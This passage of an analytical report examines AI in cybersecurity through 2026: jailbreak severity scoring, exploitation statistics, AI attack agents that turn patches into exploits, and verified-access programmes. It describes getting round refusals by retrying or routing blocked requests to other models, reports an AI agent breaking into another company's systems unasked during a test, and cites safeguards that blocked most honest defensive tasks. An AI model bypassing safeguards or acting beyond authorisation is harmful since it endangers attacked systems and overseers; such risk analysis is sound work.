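| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
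| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Reviewers add up the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had produced a new critical flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the examples at either end. A public prompt that switches off safeguards for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, and one that yields a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

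By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain was zero, so the finding that led to two models going offline would presumably rate CJS-0. A government official could reply that the score depends on which code the testers happened to try. To measure the gain properly, the testers would have to use the jailbreak on difficult targets, including some with flaws that weaker models had failed to find.

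The scale leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It also questions whether companies should own the scale used to assess their models. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he reports that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are and set the timetable for fixes on their own. A shared scale would give the two sides common terms, but in June they disagreed about the facts that go into it.

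### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, the logging flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same output today would represent zero capability gain, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The score is a good measure of what a model adds, but a poor guide to how much damage an attacker could do. It falls when other tools catch up, which may be long before owners have patched, so a model can offer no uplift on a flaw that thousands of machines still have. Attacks on Log4Shell, for example, continued well after the fix. Anthropic's categories partly allow for this by blocking exploits, as well as security tests of industrial control systems, whether or not other models could help.

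The same baseline determines which searches Fable 5 may carry out, so its safeguards loosen as rival models improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) had already warned that an ability that is advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice later, which makes fixed thresholds hard to set. A moving threshold has the opposite weakness, because the least cautious company with a capable and widely available model sets it for every company that follows the rule. Each of the others can then truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, even if attackers have gained a lot overall.

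The US government applied a different standard. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. As rivals reach that level, the government's standard brings more models under control, while Anthropic's rule blocks fewer requests. Moussouris expected many models, including foreign and open ones, to reach it within months. Once a freely downloadable model does, Anthropic's rule would let Fable 5 do the same work. The government's standard would call for controls on the downloadable model, even though copies already released could not be withdrawn.

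## July to November 2026: what attackers were seen to do

Anthropic's tests showed that a model could find flaws in bulk and turn patches into exploits, but not whether attackers were doing either. From July 2026, companies that track real attacks published figures for the year. Attackers had used few of the flaws that AI was known to have found, and were exploiting published flaws sooner than before. But zero-days still made up a large part of the total, and each company could count only the attacks it detected.

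### How often attackers used AI-found flaws

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) combined two lists of flaws found with AI's help: one of flaws credited to Anthropic, kept by VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity, and one kept by a research group at Berkeley. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws. VulnCheck concluded that AI-found flaws were no more likely to be exploited than others. Anthropic's Project Glasswing accounted for 126 of the published CVE entries, and attackers had exploited one of those.

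The two rates don't measure quite the same thing. VulnCheck's 1.4% is the 495 flaws it newly identified as exploited in the first half of 2026, whatever their age, divided by the number of flaws published in those six months. Of the 495, 148 had been public for more than a year. Without them the rate is about 1%, and it would be lower still if it counted only exploited flaws published in that half-year. Most AI-found flaws are probably recent, so attackers may exploit them somewhat more often than other flaws of the same age. With only 14 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 2.2%, so it is hard to tell.

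The low rate is reassuring about defenders' use of AI, since it suggests that their discoveries have not given attackers many usable flaws. It is much weaker evidence about attackers' own discoveries, because an attacker who finds a flaw with AI doesn't report it, and if somebody else notices the attack, the flaw is recorded as an ordinary zero-day. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports Garrity's statement that frontier models were for now more likely to help defenders than attackers. That may be right, but the 1.3% rate is not enough to establish it.

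In 2025, 28.93% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list of known exploited vulnerabilities showed signs of exploitation by the day their CVE entry appeared. In the first half of 2026, the share fell to 23.43%. This bears more directly on secret discoveries than the first figure does, because the share would probably have risen if attackers had been finding large numbers of new flaws with AI. The table shows the full breakdown.

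| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

In 2025, an average of 128 flaws per half-year were exploited by publication day, and another 40 were first exploited during the following month. Compared with those averages, the first figure fell slightly and the second nearly doubled. The median time from publication to exploitation dropped from 120 days to 80.

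Some of this would have happened even if attackers had not become any faster. There were 45% more new CVE entries than in the previous six months, so attackers had more recently published flaws to choose from. That could account for the third row's 37% rise over the half-year average for 2025, but not for the near-doubling in the second row.

VulnCheck itself was more cautious. It grouped flaws by publication date and found that attackers had exploited roughly 200 within 31 days of publication, about the same as its figures for 2024 and 2025. This count combines the first two rows of the table, so a fall in zero-days can hide a rise in flaws exploited soon after publication.

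### Google's count of exploited flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, found a similar shift. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Greig reports that Google's analysts attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws rather than to "a flood of new zero-days".

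The monthly averages largely support this. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, so N-days rose from roughly 2.5 to seven and account for about three-fifths of the growth.

Zero-days still made up about 62% of the exploited flaws in Google's 2026 count, down from about 76% the year before, so they remained important. The analysts were describing what had changed, and people who hold the reuse view can't cite their statement as evidence that attackers rarely need an unknown flaw.

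Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, the last month in the data. That is twice the monthly average for the year, and without August the average falls to nine or ten, barely above 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group has forecast that AI will change the economics of zero-days so much that criminals, who have used them sparingly, will use them in mass attacks. August might be the start of this, but one month is too little evidence to tell.

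The flaws attackers exploited were also more serious. Google rated 75 of those exploited in eight months of 2026 as high-risk, compared with 28 in all of 2025. Attackers had more high-risk flaws to choose from, too. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports 350 disclosures of high-risk flaws in August, up from 131 in January.

The figures are consistent with Google's tentative suggestion that AI helps attackers more with patches than with new flaws, but they don't show how any of the 141 exploits were developed. Faster human teams or more flaws worth exploiting could have produced the same totals.

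### BeyondTrust: found by AI, exploited after publication

The flaw that Hacktron AI's agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software is the best-known AI discovery that attackers have used. It let an outsider run commands on the system without logging in. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 13 February 2026. By then or soon after, six groups were using it to enter companies' networks, where they gained further privileges and stole data. Some installed cryptocurrency miners on the victims' machines, a low-value use of access to a corporate network, which suggests that not all of the attackers were skilled spies after a particular target.

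An AI agent had made the kind of discovery that the discovery view is about, in a product that thousands of organisations might trust with access to their computers. But the agent was working for defenders, and all the attacks in Google's account came after disclosure. If the model had refused to search for unknown flaws, it would not have made the discovery that led to the announcement attackers learned from, but the flaw would have stayed open for an attacker to find first. Refusing to help with exploits could have hindered the attackers only if they used AI, and nothing in Google's account suggests that they did. Installing the fix within three days would have protected a victim whether or not the attackers used AI.

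The same thing could happen on a larger scale as defenders find more flaws. If a product receives a steady number of fixes, the number of published flaws still open on a customer's machine is on average

open flaws = new fixes per week × weeks until the customer installs each one

A customer who gets two security fixes a week and takes 43 days to install each one has about 12 published flaws open at any time. If AI doubles the number of fixes, that rises to about 25 unless the customer installs them twice as fast. The customer is then more exposed to N-day attacks, which use published flaws, even though the software itself has become safer. The extra fixes would also leave attackers fewer secret flaws to use.

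Google's data suggest that the flaws AI finds are more useful to attackers than most. Half of the flaws Google identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's analysts think this is largely because researchers point their agents at important software. The difference needn't mean that AI is inherently better at finding dangerous flaws.

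### PaperCut: exploited before and after publication

In late August, attackers combined two zero-days in PaperCut's print-management servers, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Another campaign began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organisations. Analysts believe those attackers also used language models to build their exploits. In one case, they gained administrator rights over the victim's whole network within minutes of getting in.

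In antivirus records from 2008 to 2011, Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks spread similarly after disclosure. But the attackers who joined after disclosure in 2026 no longer had to wait for a working exploit to copy. A safeguard against using AI to find new flaws could have affected only the first attackers, and nobody has shown that they used AI. The later campaign probably did use it, but began with published information.

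### An AI framework that exploited patches on its own

On 16 November Google disclosed that attackers had automated this work. Its analysts had found an unprotected server holding a program called exploit_agent, which combined several AI agents. The program was connected to some leading commercial models and to others that ran on the attackers' own machines.

The program continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When a fix appeared, it worked out what flaw the change corrected, wrote an exploit and ran it, without a person approving the steps. This is close to what Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's June tests, except that the program attacked real websites. Two months earlier, Google had written that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

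Nobody has publicly identified the operators. Google's analysts called them Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, which is weak evidence, since anyone can write comments in Russian or have a model write them. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one comment described the access keys for the AI models as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", which suggests a trial rather than an established operation.

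The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operators seem to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Other scripts guessed passwords and installed web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script removed rival attackers' web shells. The press accounts don't include a victim count or damage estimate. They also don't establish how much of the stolen data came from the automatic exploits rather than guessed passwords.

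CyberScoop's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) describes an attack with no human involved at any stage, but the Google passage it quotes covers only finding and exploiting flaws. The presence of scripts for the later stages doesn't prove that the agents decided when to run them, and people still built the system and set it to work. Even the narrower claim is significant, because an attacker who no longer has to read each patch can watch many products at once and exploit whichever one is vulnerable.

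This is a difficult case for refusals. The first step, comparing two versions of a file, can be requested without any marker of misuse. Anthropic's July policy would block the next step, writing the exploit, but a program connected to several models can send a blocked request to another model. If that model runs on the attacker's own machine, no company can put a classifier in front of it. A refusal then helps only if the remaining models are noticeably worse at writing the exploit. Anthropic's June tests found a wide gap between models for Windows and Firefox exploits, but the gap may well be smaller for flaws in ordinary web applications, which are often simpler.

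### Ready-made attack agents

Most of the AI-run activity that Google saw was less ambitious. Attackers used free programs that security testers had built for running practice attacks with AI agents. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used one of these, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Another attacker used CAIRN while breaking into a US aerospace organisation, and a third used a modified version of PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia for flaws.

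These programs can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics when something fails. Google's analysts observed that the intrusions still relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but were faster and on a larger scale. The agents also leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. These attacks resemble the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025, but attackers no longer have to build the connecting software, so groups with fewer resources can attempt them.

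Attackers benefited from speed even without a new exploit. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers who broke into a cloud system, then used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours.

The number of published exploits is a poor measure of what attackers can do, because some AI-generated exploit code doesn't work. On 21 October, PHP, the language behind many websites, received patches for two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. VulnCheck (2026) had already noted the same problem in its figures for 2025. It tracked more than 14,400 exploits for that year's flaws and attributed much of the growth in their number to AI-generated code, some of it useless.

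### Why the figures disagree

Published figures on zero-days and on how quickly exploits appear seem to contradict one another. Verizon's figure of 29% for flaws exploited before disclosure in 2025 agrees with VulnCheck's, but Google's averages put the share of zero-days that year at about 76%. One flaw can have an exploit within a day, while VulnCheck's median is 80 days.

Much of the disagreement comes from which flaws each source counts. Google's 141 flaws amount to 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026, so Google appears to have left out attacks on flaws from earlier years. VulnCheck includes those older flaws, which are by definition not zero-days. Removing every flaw that attackers first exploited more than 31 days after publication leaves 336 of VulnCheck's flaws for 2025 and 191 for the first half of 2026. The zero-day shares are then very similar.

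| Exploited before or on publication, or before a patch | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, flaws of any age | 29% | 23% |
| VulnCheck, only flaws exploited within 31 days | 76% | 61% |
| Google, flaws disclosed in the same period | about 76% | about 62% |

The two results match more closely than their different methods would lead one to expect. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public, whereas VulnCheck goes by the date of the CVE entry, which may come later. The periods also differ, and Google includes flaws that attackers first exploited months after disclosure. But both sources show the share of zero-days falling by about 15 percentage points among recently disclosed flaws, which makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of one company's method.

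The choice of average also affects the result. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 60 days before its publication, and four others one day before, three days after, 80 days after and 900 days after. The median time from publication to first exploitation is three days, and the mean is 184 days. If an analyst leaves out the oldest flaw, the mean falls to 5.5 days and the zero-day share rises from 40% to 50%.

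Companies also have different sources of evidence. VulnCheck keeps real vulnerable machines online to see what attackers do to them. In the first half of 2026 it saw attacks on 61 listed flaws, only 12 of which were on CISA's list. Verizon's 29% is almost equal to VulnCheck's figure, but it is based on the CISA list and so describes a smaller selection of flaws. A third of VulnCheck's entries are in systems for managing website content, many of them in small WordPress add-ons. Each of these entries counts as much in VulnCheck's percentages as a flaw in Windows.

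Sources disagree even on simple totals. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity that attackers exploited in 2025, more than Google's 127 across all severities. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found only an 8% rise in disclosures in the first half of 2026, while VulnCheck found 45%. Comparing one company's figure for 2025 with another's for 2026 could therefore produce a false trend, so comparisons within a single source are much safer.

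### Zero-days that nobody detected

All these counts miss attacks that nobody noticed, and they probably miss more zero-days than N-days. Once a flaw is public, defenders know what traces to look for. If defenders detect a share a of the exploited zero-days Z, and a share b of the exploited N-days N, then

observed zero-day share = aZ ÷ (aZ + bN)

Google's averages imply about 88 zero-days and 53 N-days in the first eight months of 2026. The real detection rates are unknown, but if Google's analysts detected half of the zero-days and 90% of the N-days, the true numbers would be 176 and 59, and zero-days would make up 75% of the total instead of 62%.

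Poor detection does not explain the fall from 2025 as easily, because the zero-day share still fell if detection was equally poor in both years. For the true share to have stayed the same, the detection rate for zero-days would have had to drop by almost half relative to the rate for N-days, for example from 50% to 27%. That could happen if AI helped attackers hide, but the AI agents seen so far have mostly been conspicuous.

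Delay is a more likely source of error. The zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. If attackers began finding many more flaws with AI in the spring of 2026, some of those flaws might become public only in 2027 and be counted in that year's figures. The 2026 figures are therefore good evidence that attackers exploited published flaws faster, but much weaker evidence that they were not also collecting secret ones.

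### How analysts recognise AI use

It is even harder to establish whether AI played a part in an attack. The best evidence comes from records of what the attackers did with a model. Anthropic had such records for GTG-1002 because the attackers used its service. Otherwise, analysts have relied on attackers' mistakes. The exploit_agent server was open to the internet, and so was the server described in The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026). Files on the latter showed an operator using Claude Code in daily work on a campaign against many victims. More careful attackers may be doing the same undetected.

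Without records, analysts have to infer AI use from style, as Google did with the criminals' zero-day exploit in May. Such reconstructions can be unreliable. After an intrusion at a European government agency in October, Unit 42 said that the attackers had entered through the new PHP flaws and then used an AI agent. It inferred the use of an agent partly from commands that printed labelled sections, which a model could easily read, but a human programmer might format a script's output in the same way. Unit 42 later withdrew the claim about the PHP flaws because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (Lakshmanan, 2026).

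Records of who discovered a flaw are little better. CVE entries have no standard label for AI, and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting an entry. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, thinks people can now assume that all attackers use AI "in some capacity". If he is right, whether attackers used AI will matter less than what it contributed, and public data rarely include that information.

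### Counting flaws instead of harm

The statistics also count each exploited flaw once, whether attackers used it against one website or a million computers. The flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya both exploited would be a single entry. A rise in N-days therefore doesn't mean that N-days cause most of the damage, and a catastrophic attack would barely change the totals.

Attackers may use zero-days more often when each target is worth more, as in ransomware. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware first became known because attackers were already exploiting them as zero-days. This fits the break-even rule and suggests that the MOVEit attack was not an isolated case of criminals using a zero-day. The figure is from 2025, so AI may have contributed little to it.

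## September to December 2026: stronger models and access by verified identity

Figures on past attacks are a poor guide to attacks nobody has tried, so AI companies also set limits based on what a model can do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the higher of the company's two cyber thresholds. It released the model two days later, relying partly on refusals and partly on checks of users' identities. That autumn, AI helped expose dangerous flaws in the software behind most websites, and then weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

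### High and Critical

OpenAI calls a model "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" and "Critical" if it could bring a new kind of severe threat "with no ready precedent". A model can reach either level in two ways. Hardened targets are systems with extra protection against attack.

| Level | By carrying out attacks | By finding and exploiting flaws |
|---|---|---|
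| High | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
| Critical | "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", starting from "only a high level desired goal" | "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", unaided, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" |

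OpenAI's High level gives the ability to carry out ordinary attacks as much weight as the ability to find new flaws. A model that ran a campaign like GTG-1002 by itself could qualify without finding anything new in widely used software. The main harm OpenAI expects at this level is more attacks of existing kinds. OpenAI later explained High as the ability either to build working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

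In line with the discovery view, both ways of reaching Critical require something new, either an exploit for an unknown flaw or a novel strategy. A model that could exploit every published flaw within an hour of its patch might never count as Critical, even though WannaCry did its damage through a flaw that had already been patched.

Anthropic's July policy and the cost method that Rodriguez and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind both give zero-days less weight than OpenAI's Critical level does, though neither is a release threshold like OpenAI's. Anthropic's policy classifies requests instead of models, and gives new flaws special weight only when other models can't easily find them. Under the Google DeepMind method, cheaper labour counts as much as a cheaper exploit if it saves the same amount.

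### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI first disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that the model could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so the rating was based on zero-days.

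The public tests had become too easy to settle the question. ExploitBench gives a model 41 published flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, together with their patches. Astra scored 100%, but had probably seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published one from memory. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

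The strongest evidence came from two longer tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools and web access, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work but could not offer ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. When the experts found that the test version lacked some of the usual defences, Astra adapted its exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary account. Skilled people took weeks to do the same kind of work, according to Ablon and Bogart's figures.

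Irregular, which tested Astra separately, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. One of these zero-days would let a stranger read and change data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

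The published results fall a little short of the threshold's wording, which requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems. However, OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", and Irregular's test had no internet access. The rating was still a sensible precaution, because a flaw in a major browser or operating system exposes very many machines, and a model that fails a test may succeed with more time or better tools.

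The tests did not show that Astra could cause a catastrophe by itself. The browser exploit works only if someone opens a malicious file, and the operating-system exploit works only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. OpenAI's worst-case scenarios, which require more than this, are a worm in widely used software, disruption of industrial systems, and a major break-in to the international financial system. Only the worm depends directly on a new exploit.

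OpenAI's 2025 rules required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it delayed parts of Astra's development and held back some large training runs, one of them until 28 August. Smaller work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI then judged its own safeguards sufficient. Some of the pauses had begun earlier, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber test. Nobody had asked for that attack, so a policy of refusing users' requests could not have prevented it.

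### Refusals and wrongful blocks

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other models had written the requests to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models, and OpenAI turned off its classifiers for the test, so the percentage does not measure the share of real attackers that Astra would turn away. Half the requests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one style of jailbreak.

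An attacker can also try again. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, and the classifiers would stop some of them. One classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model then reads them and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI also blocks users outside its access programme from using agents to search for flaws on a large scale and from building exploit chains. Astra itself refuses most dual-use requests from accounts that look risky.

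OpenAI's own testers still found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it addressed them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

Before the release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might slow or stop honest work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In tests on defensive tasks, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a proof of concept with standard safeguards and 92% with the looser safeguards for approved defenders. For practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. In the clinic booking example, the researcher who wanted to send the maintainers a file that crashes their program would probably get no help with it unless OpenAI had approved her.

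### How verified access works

OpenAI began checking identities in February 2026, when it launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". Such a request could help either a defender or an attacker, so the company looks for evidence about the person making it.

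In April OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered some of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations.

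By August the programme had two tiers, described in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers' blocks on general models, although the models can still refuse. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. For advanced requests, such as building an exploit chain, GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95%. Removing the classifiers made little difference because the model itself refused nearly all of these requests.

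An applicant proves their identity and describes the work, and OpenAI reviews the application. In an organisation, an administrator then turns on access for particular people or projects. Users must usually switch this access on for a request, and may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

OpenAI narrowed access to its strongest models. By late November, it was loosening safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra only for organisations approved for Red. Individuals could apply for Blue but not for Red. The capability behind the original Astra's 92% score on proofs of concept was also available only inside an organisation approved for Red.

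In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | What it unlocks | Who can apply | Default user limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, response to break-ins, and checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | None |
| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks, offensive tools and exploits | Organisations | 75 |
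| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 |

All three tiers include recent Mythos models, so a verified individual with a paid subscription can use a successor to the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April, but not to develop exploits.

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details, describe their security work and confirm that they meet security requirements. A firm applying for Red Team Access also needs evidence of its work, such as professional accreditation or credit for a recently reported flaw. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

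Some uses are prohibited in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and anything for which the user states a malicious purpose. The last prohibition depends on what the user discloses, and a customer who has passed an identity check is unlikely to disclose a criminal motive.

### What an identity check can miss

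Verified access provides the context that a dual-use request lacks. It also makes a false story harder to pass off. The group UNC2814 told Gemini in one sentence that it was a security expert, whereas an applicant to these programmes needs documents.

But an attacker who gets through can do more than before. Suppose each of ten attackers would do one unit of harm under standard safeguards and 20 units under looser ones.

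| Policy | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Standard safeguards for everyone | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Looser safeguards for verified users, and one attacker passes | 1 × 20 + 9 × 1 = 29 |
| Looser safeguards for everyone | 10 × 20 = 200 |

On these invented numbers, identity checks lead to far less harm than opening the model to everyone, but nearly three times as much as blocking everyone. The extra risk is worthwhile only if verified defenders prevent more than 19 units of harm by finding and fixing flaws.

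The most obvious way in is to steal a verified account, which is now valuable for the model it gives access to. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for, and has required individual members to use hardware security keys since 1 September. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods even in its lowest tier from 15 December, and is phasing out long-lived access keys. These measures make a stolen password much less useful, but they help less if an intruder controls the computer on which a verified user is already working.

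Dishonest insiders are harder to stop. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher tiers, but the organisation itself confirms that it has met the security requirements. In-house and government teams also confirm that someone has authorised each test. The model cannot reliably check whether a particular target is covered. Both companies therefore also monitor what verified users do.

A well-funded attacker might set up a convincing testing firm. Such a firm can use credit for a recently reported flaw as its evidence, and AI has made flaws easier to find. A smaller firm without such a credit or an accreditation needs a year-old registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. A state-backed group could probably meet these conditions more easily than two honest specialists whose company is less than a year old.

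The same rules can exclude the defenders who need help most. A small hospital may rely on an outside contractor, but OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak users extend their access to customers, and Anthropic requires separate approval for client work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explained in October that the company also considers whether a government could force an organisation to share its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. Both are reasonable grounds for caution, but they leave some honest defenders with weaker tools because of where they live or whom they work for.

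OpenAI has started a pilot to train US state, local and tribal defenders, with a focus on water systems. OpenAI says a related meeting brought together utilities serving more than half of the US population. The pilot suits small utilities better than a general application form, because they need people who can use a model's results as well as access to the model.

### The PHP flaws

The two PHP flaws patched on 21 October, together known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take control of a web server without a password. Nearly 70% of websites use PHP, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). Few flaws found with AI's help have come closer to the kind that proponents of the discovery view fear.

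AI's share of the discovery is less clear. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. But Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that a security audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's small security team had repeatedly started and stopped work on a fix. They feared it would break other software and knew of no way for an attacker to use the flaw to run code.

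A review by AI companies in August 2026 changed their assessment. Sabin reports that an OpenAI model helped discover one of the two flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and test the repairs. Wiz, a security company, described the attack as "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". For at least one flaw, then, the mistake was already known, and the important new finding was how dangerous it could be. Maintainers often postpone fixing flaws that look hard to exploit, which becomes riskier when a model can work out the missing steps.

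The PHP Foundation published information about the flaw earlier than planned, and Booth (2026), in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*, reports that details leaked online while researchers were rushing to fix it. Governments from the United States to Japan told website owners to install the patch or consider going offline. Hundreds of sites shut down, including some Wikipedia services. Popular AI notes that the shutdowns were precautions and did not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

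Attempted attacks followed, and Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) reported real exploitation. Nothing so far suggests damage near the catastrophic threshold.

An attacker who hit, say, ten million websites would have to do an average of $20,000 of damage at each to reach $200 billion. That is implausible for most small sites, but some web servers give access to company networks, payment systems or patient records. An attacker who had found a working exploit first could have chosen those targets and attacked them before anyone had a patch.

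The case therefore supports the discovery view on how far a new exploit could reach. But refusing all such work would also block the kind of help that exposed the danger and tested the repair.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a more far-reaching finding in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had told the US government before the announcement.

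The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was valid, new, and concerned algorithms now in use.

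The flaw in the clinics' image component was a programming mistake. It affected products that used that component, and the component's maintainers could correct it. A weakness in an algorithm affects every program that depends on the algorithm, even if the programmers implemented it perfectly. Fixing it means replacing the algorithm in all of those programs, and in devices that may be difficult to update. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to the newer standards, but only to the first half of 2027.

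This is in principle the strongest case yet for worrying about novel findings, because a practical attack on a widely used algorithm could affect banks, governments and private messages at the same time, with no quick patch. But outsiders can't judge how close the companies came to such an attack. "Weakness" can mean anything from a method that breaks a system in an afternoon to one that reduces the computation needed but leaves the attack still infeasible. The official statements suggest that there is no emergency.

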